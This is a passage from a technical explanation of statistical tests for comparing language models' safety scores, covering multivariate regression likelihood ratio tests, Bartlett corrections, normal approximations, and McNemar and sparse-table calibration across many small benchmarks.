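Hotelling's test compares two models' average scores, but a developer often needs a more detailed comparison. If the prompts are in English, Spanish and Hindi, the candidate may be safer in English and less safe in Hindi, and the average over all prompts can hide both changes. The developer may also need to compare four models instead of two. Multivariate linear regression covers both situations. The likelihood ratio test extends to it, but the test statistic usually no longer follows an F distribution exactly.

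### The regression test

The data form a table with $n$ rows. Each row holds scores on $m$ criteria and the values of $p$ predictors, such as the language of the prompt, its harm category or the type of attack. The regression model is

$$Y=XB+E.$$

Here $Y$ contains the scores, $X$ contains the predictors, and $B$ contains the unknown effects, with one row per predictor and one column per criterion. The rows of the error matrix $E$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The null hypothesis is $CB=0$, where $C$ has $r$ rows. Each row of $C$ defines a *contrast*, a weighted combination of the predictors' effects that is zero on every criterion if the null hypothesis is true.

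Suppose the 40 shared prompts in the earlier example with 20 criteria come in three languages. Each row of $Y$ holds the differences between the two models' scores on one prompt. $X$ has one column per language, with a 1 in the column for the prompt's language and 0 elsewhere, so each row of $B$ is the average gap between the models in one language. The developer can then test three claims.

| Null hypothesis | Contrasts $r$ | Degrees of freedom $mr$ |
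|---|---|---|
| The gap averaged over the three languages is zero | 1 | 20 |
| The gap is the same in every language | 2 | 40 |
| There is no gap in any language | 3 | 60 |

To compute the statistic, the analyst fits $B$ by least squares and collects the squares and cross-products of the residuals in an $m\times m$ matrix $S_E$. Refitting under the null hypothesis gives larger residuals, and the matrix $S_X$ is the increase. With $\hat B$ for the least squares estimate,

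$$S_X=(C\hat B)^\top\left[C(X^\top X)^{-1}C^\top\right]^{-1}C\hat B,\qquad W=n\log\frac{|S_E+S_X|}{|S_E|}=n\sum_i\log(1+\lambda_i),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $S_E^{-1}S_X$. At most $\min(m,r)$ of them are non-zero. The theory requires $n>p+m$, because with too few rows $S_E$ has no inverse.

### Exact distributions

With one contrast there is a single non-zero eigenvalue $\lambda$, and

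$$F=\frac{n-p-m+1}{m}\,\lambda$$

follows an F distribution with $m$ and $n-p-m+1$ degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis. Setting $p=1$ gives Hotelling's test. For the gap averaged over three languages, the degrees of freedom are 20 and 18 instead of 20 and 20, because estimating two more averages uses up two of them. A developer who tests one contrast between two models therefore needs no approximation, whatever covariates the regression includes.

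Two contrasts also have an exact F law. The analyst replaces $\lambda$ in the formula by $\sqrt{(1+\lambda_1)(1+\lambda_2)}-1$ and doubles both degrees of freedom. With three or more contrasts (and more than two criteria) there is generally no such shortcut. There is still an exact description, a textbook result that He, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio Test in Multivariate Linear Regression*, use in their proofs. If $m\ge r$, then $W$ has the same distribution as

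$$-n\,(\log V_1+\dots+\log V_r),$$

where the $V_i$ are independent beta variables with parameters $(n-p-m+r-i+1)/2$ and $m/2$. A computer can draw a million such sums in seconds, so the correct cut-off is available for any number of contrasts as long as the errors are normal.

The beta variables also show how inaccurate the usual p-value is. If there is no gap in any language, $W$ has a mean of 89.7 and a standard deviation of 16.8, whereas the chi-square distribution with 60 degrees of freedom has a mean of 60 and a 5% cut-off of 79.1. A test at the nominal 5% level therefore rejects a true null hypothesis about 72% of the time, about twice the 35% for the simple comparison on the same 40 prompts. With the Bartlett correction, the rate is still about 9%.

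### How large the regression can be

He and colleagues work out how fast $m$, $p$ and $r$ can grow with $n$ before the chi-square approximation fails. If $mr$ grows without limit while $m$, $p$ and $r$ all become small relative to $n$, the size converges to the nominal level if and only if

$$\frac{\sqrt{mr}\,(p+m/2-r/2)}{n}\to0.$$

The Bartlett correction multiplies $W$ by $1-b/n$, with $b=p+(m-r+1)/2$. The condition then becomes

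$$\frac{\sqrt{mr}\,(m^2+r^2)}{n^2}\to0.$$

If the predictors are fixed and the number of criteria $m$ grows, the left-hand sides scale as $m^{3/2}/n$ and $m^{5/2}/n^2$. So $m$ must grow more slowly than $n^{2/3}$ without the correction and $n^{4/5}$ with it. These exponents are the same as for the test that all averages are zero. If $m$, $p$ and $r$ all grow at the same rate, the exponents fall to $1/2$ and $2/3$.

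The second condition doesn't contain $p$. The distribution of the beta variables depends on $n$ and $p$ only through $n-p$, so including $p$ predictors has the same effect on it as removing $p$ prompts. But $W$ multiplies the sum of logarithms by the full $n$, which makes $W$ too large, and the Bartlett factor corrects this. For fixed $m$ and $r$, the plain test requires $p/n$ to approach zero, while the corrected test only requires $n-p$ to grow.

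The Bartlett factor also implies that the mean of $W$ is too high by about $mrb/n$. In chi-square standard deviations, this excess is

$$\delta\approx\sqrt{\frac{mr}{2}}\;\frac{b}{n}.$$

The main text of the preprint by He and colleagues has $\sqrt{mr}$ instead of $\sqrt{mr/2}$, although the proof in its supplement includes the missing $1/\sqrt2$. This error does not affect the limits, but using the printed formula to predict the bias of a particular test gives a value 41% too large.

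### A normal approximation

For larger regressions, He and colleagues replace the chi-square distribution with a normal one. Write

$$L=\log\frac{(n+r-p-m)(n-p)}{(n-p-m)(n+r-p)}.$$

Then $W$ is approximately normal with variance $2n^2L$ and mean

$$-n\left[\left(n-m-p-\tfrac12\right)L+r\log\frac{n+r-p-m}{n+r-p}+m\log\frac{n-p}{n+r-p}\right].$$

The approximation requires only that $mr$ and $n-p-\max(m-r,0)$ both grow. Unlike earlier results of this kind, it does not need the dimensions to stay in fixed proportion to $n$.

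A chi-square distribution can't match both the mean and the variance of $W$ because its variance is always twice its mean. In one of the paper's simulation settings, with $n=100$, $m=20$, $p=50$ and $r=30$, the formulas give $W$ a mean of 1,145 and a variance of 4,463, a ratio of 3.9. The plain test uses a chi-square distribution with 600 degrees of freedom and a cut-off of 658, so it would almost always reject. A noncentral chi-square distribution, the sum of squares of normal variables whose means are not all zero, has a second parameter to adjust, but in some large regressions it would need a negative number of degrees of freedom to match both moments. The Bartlett correction changes the ratio by rescaling $W$, but it isn't accurate enough in this setting either, where its size is about 17%.

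He and colleagues checked the boundaries on simulated normal data with $n=100$ and $n=300$, using 10,000 repetitions per setting. They set one or more of the dimensions to a power of $n$ and raised the exponent in steps of $1/24$. With two predictors, two contrasts and a growing number of criteria, the false alarm rate began to climb near an exponent of $2/3$ for the plain test and $4/5$ for the corrected test. When all three dimensions grew together, it began to climb near $1/2$ for the plain test and $2/3$ for the corrected test. When only $p$ grew, the corrected test's false alarm rate stayed near the intended level for exponents approaching 1. The normal approximation kept the rate near that level as each dimension increased.

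He and colleagues also simulated data that are not normal. In one set of simulations they rounded the predictors and the scores to six levels between −3 and 3, and in another they drew the errors from t distributions with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, which produce extreme values much more often than the normal distribution does. The power curves looked much like those for normal data. The six-level scores resemble a graded harmfulness scale, so this result is somewhat reassuring for evaluations that use one, but it provides little evidence about rare pass-or-fail failures. No general proof supports the simulation results, and He and colleagues call the non-normal case an open problem.

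### Four models with their own prompts

Suppose a developer compares four models on 20 criteria and each model answers a different set of 50 prompts. The table has $n=200$ rows, each with the 20 scores of one answer. There are $p=4$ predictors, one per model, and the joint null hypothesis is that all four models have the same average score on every criterion. This requires three contrasts per criterion (model A against each of the others), so the test has $20\times3=60$ degrees of freedom. Statisticians call this multivariate analysis of variance, or MANOVA.

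Here $b=4+(20-3+1)/2=13$, so the Bartlett factor is $1-13/200=0.935$. The mean of $W$ is about $60/0.935=64.2$ instead of 60, and the plain chi-square test has a size of about 11%. The bias formula gives $\delta=\sqrt{30}\times0.065=0.36$, close to the 0.39 from the exact mean. Without the factor $1/\sqrt2$, it would give 0.50.

The sizes below are calculated from the beta variables for four models and 20 criteria, using a scaled chi-square distribution with the exact mean and variance of $W$.

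| Prompts per model | Plain chi-square | Bartlett correction | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 50 | 11% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

The Bartlett correction does better than the normal approximation in every row. With 60 degrees of freedom, $W$ is still noticeably skewed to the right, so the normal curve's upper tail is too thin. The normal approximation is better in much larger regressions, such as the one with 600 degrees of freedom.

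*On the Phase Transition of Wilk's Phenomenon* (He et al.) gives a leading-term formula for the size of this test too. The formula predicts 8.7% with 50 prompts per model, so it again underestimates the bias.

### Four models on the same prompts

If all four models answer the same prompts, the 200 rows are no longer independent, because a hard prompt affects four of them at once. The analyst can subtract model A's scores from those of the other three, which leaves one vector of $3\times20=60$ differences per prompt. The joint null hypothesis is that all 60 average differences are zero. This is Hotelling's problem with 60 variables, so the exact F law applies again.

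With 200 shared prompts, the F distribution has 60 and 140 degrees of freedom, and the plain chi-square test would have a size of about 27%. However, 200 shared prompts require 800 graded answers. If the developer can grade only 200 answers, there are 50 shared prompts, which is fewer than the 60 differences, so $T^2$ does not exist. The covariance matrix of the 60 differences has 1,830 distinct entries, whereas the test with separate prompts assumes one $20\times20$ matrix for all models, with 210 distinct entries.

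With an additional assumption, the analyst can return to the table of 200 rows and add a predictor for each of the 50 shared prompts. On each criterion, each prompt must shift the scores of all four models by the same amount, and the remaining errors must be independent across models with a common covariance matrix. Then $p=53$, with 50 predictors for the prompts and 3 for the differences between models, and $r=3$ as before.

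The plain chi-square test is useless in this regression, since the mean of $W$ is 87 and the size is about 68%. The Bartlett factor is 0.69, and the corrected test has a size of about 5.1%. This is the case where $p$ is a large fraction of $n$ but $m$ and $r$ are small. The calculated size assumes a common shift. It no longer applies if some models are much more sensitive than others to a particular kind of attack, because their errors on those prompts remain correlated.

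### Adding more models

A public leaderboard may compare dozens of models. In the version with separate prompts, He and colleagues let the number of models $k$ grow along with the number of criteria. With $n$ for the total number of prompts, the plain approximation works if and only if

$$\frac{\sqrt{mk}\,(m+k)}{n}\to0,$$

and the corrected one if and only if

$$\frac{\sqrt{mk}\,(m^2+k^2)}{n^2}\to0.$$

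The two numbers play symmetric roles. If $m$ stays fixed, $k$ must grow more slowly than $n^{2/3}$ without the correction. With the correction the second expression behaves like $k^{5/2}/n^2$, so the limit is $n^{4/5}$. If $m$ and $k$ grow at the same rate, the two expressions behave like $k^2/n$ and $k^3/n^2$, which gives exponents of $1/2$ and $2/3$. (The preprint's discussion of the corrected test gives $1/2$ for both of its examples, but this contradicts the condition stated just before it and the regression results.)

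If each model answers $q$ prompts of its own, then $n=kq$, and with $m$ fixed the first expression behaves like $\sqrt k/q$. As with separate benchmarks, adding models without adding prompts per model therefore makes the approximation worse. For 25 models with 20 prompts each and five criteria, the plain test has size about 8%. Increasing the number of models to 100 raises $\delta$ from 0.25 to 0.42.

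### Comparing averages and covariances together

Two models can have the same average toxicity even though one model's scores vary far more. They can also differ in whether privacy leaks and harmful advice tend to occur in the same answers. The tests so far do not check for these differences, and when the models get separate prompts, the tests assume that all models share one covariance matrix. A broader test uses the joint null hypothesis that the models have the same averages and the same covariance matrix.

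Jiang and Yang (2013), in *Central Limit Theorems for Classical Likelihood Ratio Tests for High-Dimensional Normal Distributions*, derive a normal approximation for this test and five related ones when $m$ grows in proportion to the sample size. The likelihood ratio compares the determinants of the models' separate covariance estimates with that of a pooled estimate around the overall average. With $k$ models, the test has $m(k-1)(m+3)/2$ degrees of freedom. For three models, that is 40 with five criteria and 990 with 30, because every variance and covariance has to match.

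Each simulation used three groups of 100 normal observations, equivalent to three models with 100 prompts each, and was repeated 10,000 times for each number of variables. The chi-square column includes the Bartlett correction. The last column shows the normal-limit test's power against one alternative, in which the groups differ in both averages and covariances.

| Criteria | Size, corrected chi-square | Size, normal limit | Power, normal limit |
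|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1% | 6.2% | 74% |
| 30 | 7.4% | 5.9% | 87% |
| 60 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 69% |
| 90 | 100% | 4.9% | 35% |

With five criteria, the corrected chi-square test is more accurate than the test based on the normal limit, but with 60 it gives a false alarm in nearly half of all evaluations. The normal-limit test keeps the false alarm rate at its intended level even with 90 criteria, but it has less power by then because a $90\times90$ covariance estimate from 100 prompts is very unstable. The number of criteria must be smaller than the number of prompts for each model, not just the total across models, because otherwise one of the determinants is zero.

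For the test of equal covariances alone, Jiang and Yang report much worse sizes for the corrected chi-square test, 26% with 30 criteria and almost 100% with 60. These figures don't fit their own limit theorem, which gives a mean and standard deviation for the statistic that imply sizes of about 6% and 44%, close to those for the combined test. The corrected test therefore probably starts to fail at a higher number of criteria than the reported sizes suggest. With the normal limit, the sizes are 8.1% with five criteria and about 5% with 30 or more.

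Rejecting the combined hypothesis doesn't show whether the averages or the covariances differ. A developer who only wants to know which model is safer on average could mistake a change in variability for a change in safety. Covariance tests also depend more on the assumption of normality than tests of averages do, and Jiang and Yang leave open how all six tests behave on non-normal data.

### Which differences the test can detect

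When there is only one contrast, $S_E^{-1}S_X$ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and any sensible test uses it. With many contrasts, the same total difference can lie in one direction or be spread over several. For example, it lies in one direction if one of thirty models leaks more private data and all the models are otherwise alike, but is spread over many directions if many models differ from one another in unrelated ways.

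In their regression paper, He and colleagues show that the likelihood ratio test is better at detecting spread-out differences. They describe the true differences, measured relative to the noise, by a matrix $\Omega$ whose rank is the number of directions. They let $m$, $p$ and $r$ grow in proportion to $n$ and assume that $\Omega/n$ has a fixed number of non-zero eigenvalues $\delta_1,\delta_2,\dots$ The power of the test then tends to

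$$1-\Phi\left(z_\alpha-A\sum_j\log\left[1+\frac{\delta_j}{1+(r-p)/n}\right]\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $z_\alpha$ is the normal cut-off and $A$ is a positive constant that does not depend on the $\delta_j$.

The logarithm explains the preference. When $r=p$ and the eigenvalues add up to 3, the sum of logarithms is $\log4=1.39$ if one direction holds the whole total, and $3\log2=2.08$ if three directions hold 1 each. The power also stays below 1 however large $n$ becomes, because the number of criteria and contrasts increases too, and the random variation they add grows as fast as the signal.

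S. N. Roy proposed a test in 1953 that uses only the largest eigenvalue. Iain Johnstone later showed that, for large dimensions, its null distribution is approximately the Tracy–Widom distribution. If one $\delta_j$ is well above a certain threshold, the power of this test can approach 1 while the likelihood ratio test still misses some differences. Below the threshold, the likelihood ratio test may be more powerful.

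He and colleagues combine the two. Let $T_1$ be $W$ after subtracting its approximate mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and let $T_2$ be the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of $S_E^{-1}S_X$, centred and scaled as Johnstone prescribes. (The preprint's definition of $T_2$ has $S_E$ where $S_X$ belongs. As printed, the underlying ratio would not grow with the largest difference between the models.) The combined statistic is

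$$T_3=\begin{cases}T_1+T_2 & \text{if } T_2\ge F_n,\\ T_1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad F_n=\max(\log\log n,\,2).$$

The test compares $T_3$ with the usual normal cut-off. Since the added term is never negative, $T_3$ rejects whenever $T_1$ does, so it cannot have less power, but it also gives a few more false alarms. For any $n$ up to about 1,600, the threshold $F_n$ is 2, and a Tracy–Widom variable exceeds 2 with probability about 1%, so the false-alarm rate should rise by at most about one percentage point.

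In simulations with $n=100$, $m=20$, $p=50$ and $r=30$, the largest-eigenvalue test had more power than the likelihood ratio test when one direction held all or nearly all of the difference. The likelihood ratio test became the more powerful of the two as the number of important directions increased. The combined test's power was close to that of the better test in every case. Four models differ in at most three directions, so the choice of test matters less for them than for a large leaderboard or a regression with many languages and attack types.

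## Fifty benchmarks with a handful of prompts each

In the separate-prompt layout, each benchmark has its own prompts, so the developer has no covariances to estimate. Suppose there are $K=50$ benchmarks with $n=10$ prompts each, and both models answer all 500 prompts. The joint statistic $W=W_1+\dots+W_K$ is the sum of 50 independent terms, one per benchmark.

With 500 prompts for 50 averages, each term depends on only ten prompts, and the small errors in the 50 terms add up.

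### Continuous scores

Assume first that the differences between the models' scores are normal, with a separate unknown variance on each benchmark. The term for benchmark $i$ is then the paired formula from the start, $W_i=n\log\{1+t_i^2/(n-1)\}$. If the models do not differ, $t_i$ follows a t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which determines the mean and variance of $W_i$ exactly. Two short formulas come very close:

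$$E[W_i]\approx\frac{n(2n-1)}{2(n-1)^2},\qquad \text{Var}[W_i]\approx\frac{2n^3}{(n-1)^3}.$$

For $n=10$, each benchmark's term in $W$ has mean 1.17 and variance 2.74, while a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom has mean 1 and variance 2. This difference has little effect with a single benchmark, where the test rejects a true null hypothesis about 7% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. With 50 benchmarks, $W$ has a mean of 58.6 and a standard deviation of 11.7. The chi-square cut-off for 50 degrees of freedom is 67.5, only 0.76 standard deviations above that mean, so the test rejects a true null hypothesis about 22% of the time.

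The same calculation for other numbers of prompts, always with 50 benchmarks, gives the following.

| Prompts per benchmark | Total prompts | Mean of $W$ | Standard deviation | Size, chi-square cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 70.1 | 13.9 | 55% |
| 10 | 500 | 58.6 | 11.7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 11% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 52.6 | 10.5 | 9% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 50.8 | 10.2 | 6% |

Most of the error comes from estimating 50 variances from ten prompts each. If the developer could assume that all benchmarks share one variance, they could estimate it from all 500 prompts, and the size with the chi-square cut-off would be about 9% instead of 22%. They could also use an exact F test with 50 and 450 degrees of freedom. However, there is little reason to expect toxicity scores and privacy scores to vary equally, even after rescaling.

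### How many benchmarks a given total supports

The earlier formula for the excess in the mean of $W$, measured in standard deviations, was $\delta=(c/n)\sqrt{f/2}$. With $c=1.5$ and $f=K$ it becomes

$$\delta\approx1.06\,\frac{\sqrt K}{n}.$$

As $K$ grows, both $W$ and the chi-square distribution become approximately normal by the central limit theorem. The two agree in the limit only if this shift disappears, so the approximation is valid only if $\sqrt K/n$ tends to zero. Under that condition $n$ must also grow, so the variance of each term tends to 2.

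The total number of prompts is $N=nK$. Substituting $n=N/K$ gives

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{n}=\frac{K^{3/2}}{N}=\left(\frac{K}{N^{2/3}}\right)^{3/2},$$

so the condition is equivalent to $K/N^{2/3}\to0$. This exponent also appeared for shared prompts, where He and colleagues proved that the number of criteria must grow more slowly than $n^{2/3}$. The meaning is different here because $N$ counts all prompts on all benchmarks. A developer who quadruples the number of benchmarks has to double the number of prompts on each one to keep $\delta$ the same, and therefore needs eight times as many prompts in total.

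### Correcting the cut-off

The simplest fix is to use the exact mean and variance of $W$, which are available. For 50 benchmarks of ten prompts each, the test then rejects when $W$ exceeds 77.9, which is 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. The size is 5.9% rather than 5% because $W$ is still somewhat skewed to the right.

Keeping the chi-square shape and correcting only the mean works better. Multiplying 67.5 by 1.172 gives a cut-off of 79.1 and a size of 5.0%. The Bartlett factor of He and colleagues, which is $1-1.5/n=0.85$ for a single criterion and ten prompts, gives a size of 4.8%. After this correction, the mean of each term is too low by about $1/(4n^2)$, so the condition on the number of benchmarks becomes $\sqrt K/n^2\to0$, or equivalently $K/N^{4/5}\to0$, where $N$ is the total number of prompts. With ten prompts per benchmark, the remaining shift would be only 0.08 standard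 deviations at 1,000 benchmarks.

The developer can also simulate the null distribution by drawing 50 values from a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, converting each to $W_i$, adding up the results, and repeating this 100,000 times. The 95th percentile of the sums is the cut-off. If the benchmarks have different numbers of prompts, the simulation draws each value using that benchmark's degrees of freedom, and the formula-based repair adds up the benchmarks' individual means and variances.

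All of these repairs assume that the differences are normally distributed. Ten prompts per benchmark are too few to check that assumption, and it is clearly false for pass-or-fail scores.

### Pass-or-fail scores on paired prompts

A prompt given to both models and scored pass or fail has four possible outcomes: both models pass, both fail, only model A fails, or only model B fails. Let $b_i$ be the number of prompts on benchmark $i$ where only A fails, $c_i$ the number where only B fails, and $k_i=b_i+c_i$ the number of discordant prompts. The null hypothesis is that the two kinds of discordant prompt are equally likely.

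The prompts on which the models agree drop out of the likelihood ratio. Both the restricted and the unrestricted fit estimate the same probability for "both pass" and the same probability for "both fail", so those factors cancel. They also estimate the same overall probability of a discordant prompt, $k_i/n$. The unrestricted fit divides it in the observed proportions, and the restricted fit divides it equally. What remains is

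$$W_i=2\left[b_i\log\frac{2b_i}{k_i}+c_i\log\frac{2c_i}{k_i}\right],$$

where a term with a zero count is zero. This is the earlier statistic for a judge's wins, with the discordant prompts as the comparisons.

Psychologist Quinn McNemar made the same reduction in 1947 and compared $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The exact version of his test avoids this approximation by comparing $b$ with the distribution of heads in $k$ tosses of a fair coin, where $k$ is the number of discordant prompts. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply the exact test to compressed language models. They use a one-sided version because they only want to know whether compression made the model worse.

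One of their control runs supports the coin-toss assumption. They ran an unchanged Llama model twice on 25,282 prompts, and rounding errors changed the score on 331 of them. The second run was worse on 163 and better on 168. So discordant prompts alone do not show that two models differ, and a developer who flags a candidate because many scores flipped will raise false alarms.

The coin-toss distribution also gives the exact mean and variance of $W_i$ for each number of discordant prompts.

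| Discordant prompts $k_i$ | Mean of $W_i$ | Variance of $W_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.84 |
| Chi-square, one degree of freedom | 1 | 2 |

A benchmark with a single discordant prompt adds $2\log2=1.39$ to $W$ whichever model fails, even though it provides no evidence. If each of the 50 benchmarks had exactly one discordant prompt, $W$ would always be 69.3. This exceeds the cut-off of 67.5 for 50 degrees of freedom, so the test would always reject.

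### Thirty benchmarks with two discordant prompts each

Suppose that 30 of the 50 benchmarks have two discordant prompts each and the other 20 have none. On each of the 30, either the same model fails both discordant prompts, which gives $W_i=4\log2=2.77$, or each model fails one, which gives $W_i=0$. Under the null hypothesis that the models are equally safe, each result has probability one half. The joint statistic is therefore 2.77 times the number of benchmarks on which the same model fails both, and under the null that number has the same distribution as the number of heads in 30 fair coin tosses.

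The developer has to decide how many degrees of freedom to use. Counting only the 30 benchmarks with discordant prompts gives a cut-off of 43.8, which $W$ exceeds if the prompts agree on at least 16 benchmarks, and the probability of this is 43%. Counting all 50 benchmarks gives a cut-off of 67.5, which $W$ exceeds if they agree on at least 25, and the probability of this is 0.02%. The first test raises a false alarm almost half the time, the second hardly ever rejects, and neither choice of degrees of freedom is correct.

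Under the binomial distribution, agreement on at least 20 of the 30 benchmarks has probability 4.9%, so the calibrated test rejects at 20 or more agreements. Centring and scaling $W$ gives the same rule here. $W$ has mean 41.6 and standard deviation 7.6, so the normal cut-off is 54.1, which lies between the values of $W$ for 19 and 20 agreements.

Real benchmarks will have different numbers of discordant prompts, so the easiest way to get a p-value is by simulation. Each run tosses $k_i$ fair coins for each benchmark, calculates $W_i$ and sums the $W_i$ across benchmarks. The p-value is the proportion of simulated sums at least as large as the observed one. The simulation keeps every $k_i$ at its observed value, so it needs no estimate of any model's failure rate. Benchmarks without discordant prompts add zero to both the observed and simulated sums, and the developer no longer has to choose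 the degrees of freedom.

### Other ways to combine the benchmarks

Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine exact McNemar tests. The pooled test adds up the $b_i$ and the $c_i$ across benchmarks and applies one test to the totals. The max-drop test uses only the benchmark with the largest standardised decline and simulates its null distribution with coin tosses. Fisher's method adds up $-2\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the p-value for benchmark $i$, and compares the sum with a cut-off from the chi-square distribution with $2K$ degrees of freedom.

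On simulated data with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test had the most power when all benchmarks declined equally, and the max-drop test had the most when only one did. Fisher's method had power between theirs in both cases. With many benchmarks, it rejected the null hypothesis slightly too rarely, because p-values from coin tosses can take only certain values.

These simulations used 500 to 10,000 prompts per benchmark and a 10% chance of a discordant prompt, so each benchmark had about 50 discordant prompts or more. But if each benchmark has only two discordant prompts, the only possible one-sided p-values are 0.25, 0.75 and 1. With 30 such benchmarks, Fisher's statistic passes its cut-off of 79.1 only if the candidate alone fails both prompts on at least 29 of them. If the models are equally safe, the probability of this is about $10^{-16}$. As before, the problem comes from using a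 chi-square cut-off for discrete data, and simulation corrects it.

The max-drop test has correct size in this case but no power, because no outcome can be significant. The worst possible result on any benchmark is two failures by the candidate, and when the models are equally safe, this happens on at least one of the 30 benchmarks 99.98% of the time.

### Getting more discordant prompts

Only discordant prompts carry information, so their number matters more than the total number of prompts. Kübler and colleagues show that, in large samples, removing prompts on which the models agree does not change the test's power. They recommend removing prompts on which the models are unlikely to disagree.

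To find such prompts, they ran one model ten times with some randomness in its answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions. The score never changed on 5,604 of them. They then compared the original model with two compressed versions. The remaining questions, little more than half the set, included 86% of the discordant prompts for one version and 89% for the other.

Safety evaluators could select prompts in the same way, by keeping those on which the current model fails in some runs but not others. This could help most where failures are rare. The selection has to use separate runs from the final comparison. The failure rate on the selected prompts also no longer estimates the rate on ordinary ones. Selecting this way could leave out prompts on which the current model never fails but the candidate does, which a developer testing for new faults would want to include.

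### Published counts without pairing

Published results often give only the number of failures for each model on each benchmark. The discordant prompts are then unknown, and the analyst has to work with a 2-by-2 table of models against outcomes. The statistic for one table is

$$W_i=2\sum_{\text{cells}}\text{observed}\times\log\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{expected}},$$

where the expected counts assume that both models have the benchmark's combined failure rate.

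If both models answered the same prompts, ignoring the pairing wastes information. Kübler and colleagues consider two models that are each correct about half the time and disagree on 10% of prompts. Treating their scores as independent makes the standard error of the difference about 2.2 times too large.

The chi-square approximation is unreliable even if the models answered different prompts. The table below uses an exact calculation for one benchmark with ten prompts per model, then extends it to 50 such benchmarks with a normal approximation adjusted for skew. Both models have the same failure rate on every benchmark.

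| Failure rate | Expected failures per model | Mean of $W_i$ | Size, 50 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.48 | practically 0 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.20 | 21% |
| 20% | 2 | 1.23 | 28% |
| 50% | 5 | 1.09 | 13% |

At a failure rate of 2%, neither model fails on two thirds of the benchmarks. Those benchmarks contribute zero to $W$ but still add a degree of freedom each, so $W$ has a mean of about 24, while the cut-off is 67.5. At a failure rate of 50%, each term is only slightly too large, but over 50 benchmarks this raises the false-alarm rate to 13%. The false-alarm rate is highest between these two failure rates, in a range that is plausible for adversarial prompts. An analyst who knows only that the data are sparse therefore cannot tell whether the test rejects too often or too rarely.

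The correct calibration resembles the one for paired prompts. The two models together failed $t_i$ times in 20 answers on benchmark $i$. If they are equally safe, every way of distributing those $t_i$ failures among the 20 answers is equally likely. The computer assigns the failures at random, recalculates $W$ and repeats.

### Evidence from sparse tables

Koehler and Larntz (1978) found the same pattern in a related problem, testing whether counts in many categories fit specified probabilities. In *An Empirical Investigation of Goodness-of-Fit Statistics for Sparse Multinomials*, they simulated 2,500 data sets for each combination of categories and sample size. With 100 equally likely categories and an expected count of 0.5 per category, the likelihood ratio test at a nominal 5% level rejected only 0.24% of the time. At an expected count of 5, it rejected 12.6% of the time. With 1,000 categories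 and an expected count of 1, it rejected 98% of the time.

The excess was greatest near an expected count of 2, which matches the row for a 20% failure rate in the table above. They also report Larntz's earlier result that the test rejects too often when the smallest expected counts are between 2 and 4.

Empty categories explain much of this. If the expected count is 2 and the observed count is 0, the category adds 4 to the likelihood ratio statistic but only 2 to Pearson's statistic, the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected. Pearson's statistic increases more when an observation falls in a category with a very small expected count. A single observation where 0.1 was expected adds about 2.8 to the likelihood ratio statistic and 8.1 to Pearson's.

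In simulations with equally likely categories, Koehler and Larntz also found that a normal approximation with the appropriate mean and variance was adequate for 15 or more observations, provided that the squared sample size was more than ten times the number of categories. The approximation needs the correct variance as well as the correct mean. At an expected count of 0.5, the mean per category is 1.007, close to the chi-square value of 1, but the variance is only 0.56 instead of 2.

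Müller and Osius (2001) later proved, in *Asymptotic normality of goodness-of-fit statistics for sparse Poisson data*, that suitably standardised versions of both statistics become normal as the number of cells grows, even if some expected counts stay small. *Double asymptotics for the chi-square statistic* (2016) examines samples so sparse that the sample size grows only like the square root of the number of categories, where the normal approximation may fail. For a developer with a handful of discordant prompts in total, the exact distribution is safer than any normal cut-off.

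### Whether Pearson's statistic is a way out

For a single sparse table, Pearson's statistic is often the better choice. Agresti and Yang (1987), in *An empirical investigation of some effects of sparseness in contingency tables*, simulated 5,000 tables of 50 observations with independent row and column variables. At a nominal 5% level, the likelihood ratio test rejected independence in 12.6% of the 6×6 tables and none of the 10×10 tables. Pearson's test rejected it in 4.3% and 3.6%, respectively.

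Theoretical results are similar. *Bounds for the chi-square approximation of the power divergence family of statistics* (2021) notes that Pearson's statistic keeps its chi-square limit as the number of categories grows if the smallest expected count also grows. *Pearson's chi-squared statistics* (Xu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) proposes a modified statistic with adjusted degrees of freedom for large numbers of categories. In simulations, it had more accurate size and better power than the original.

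These results do not carry over to a sum of many 2-by-2 tables. With ten prompts per model, Pearson's statistic for one benchmark has a mean of $20/19=1.05$ when there is at least one failure, and the statistic is zero or undefined when there are none. At a 2% failure rate its overall mean is 0.35, which is further below 1 than the likelihood ratio term's mean of 0.48. Dropping benchmarks with no failures corrects the mean but not the variance, because a benchmark with a single failure always contributes 1.05. The resulting test rarely gives false positives, but it also rarely detects real differences.

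The variance can also be too large, as Park (2017), in *Testing homogeneity of proportions from sparse binomial data*, shows for a neighbouring problem. He tests whether many groups share one event rate, which corresponds to asking whether one model fails equally often on every benchmark. With $n$ trials per group and a common rate $\pi$, each group adds

$$2-\frac6n+\frac1{n\pi(1-\pi)}$$

to the variance of the Pearson-type sum. For ten prompts and a 2% failure rate this is 6.5, more than three times the chi-square value. In one of Park's examples, where the number of trials per group equals the number of groups and the expected number of events per group is 1, the size of a nominal 5% test tends to 9% as the number of groups grows. His repair is to replace the chi-square variance with the correct one. Using Pearson's statistic thus does not remove the need for calibration when there are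 many small benchmarks.

### Pooling the benchmarks in one direction

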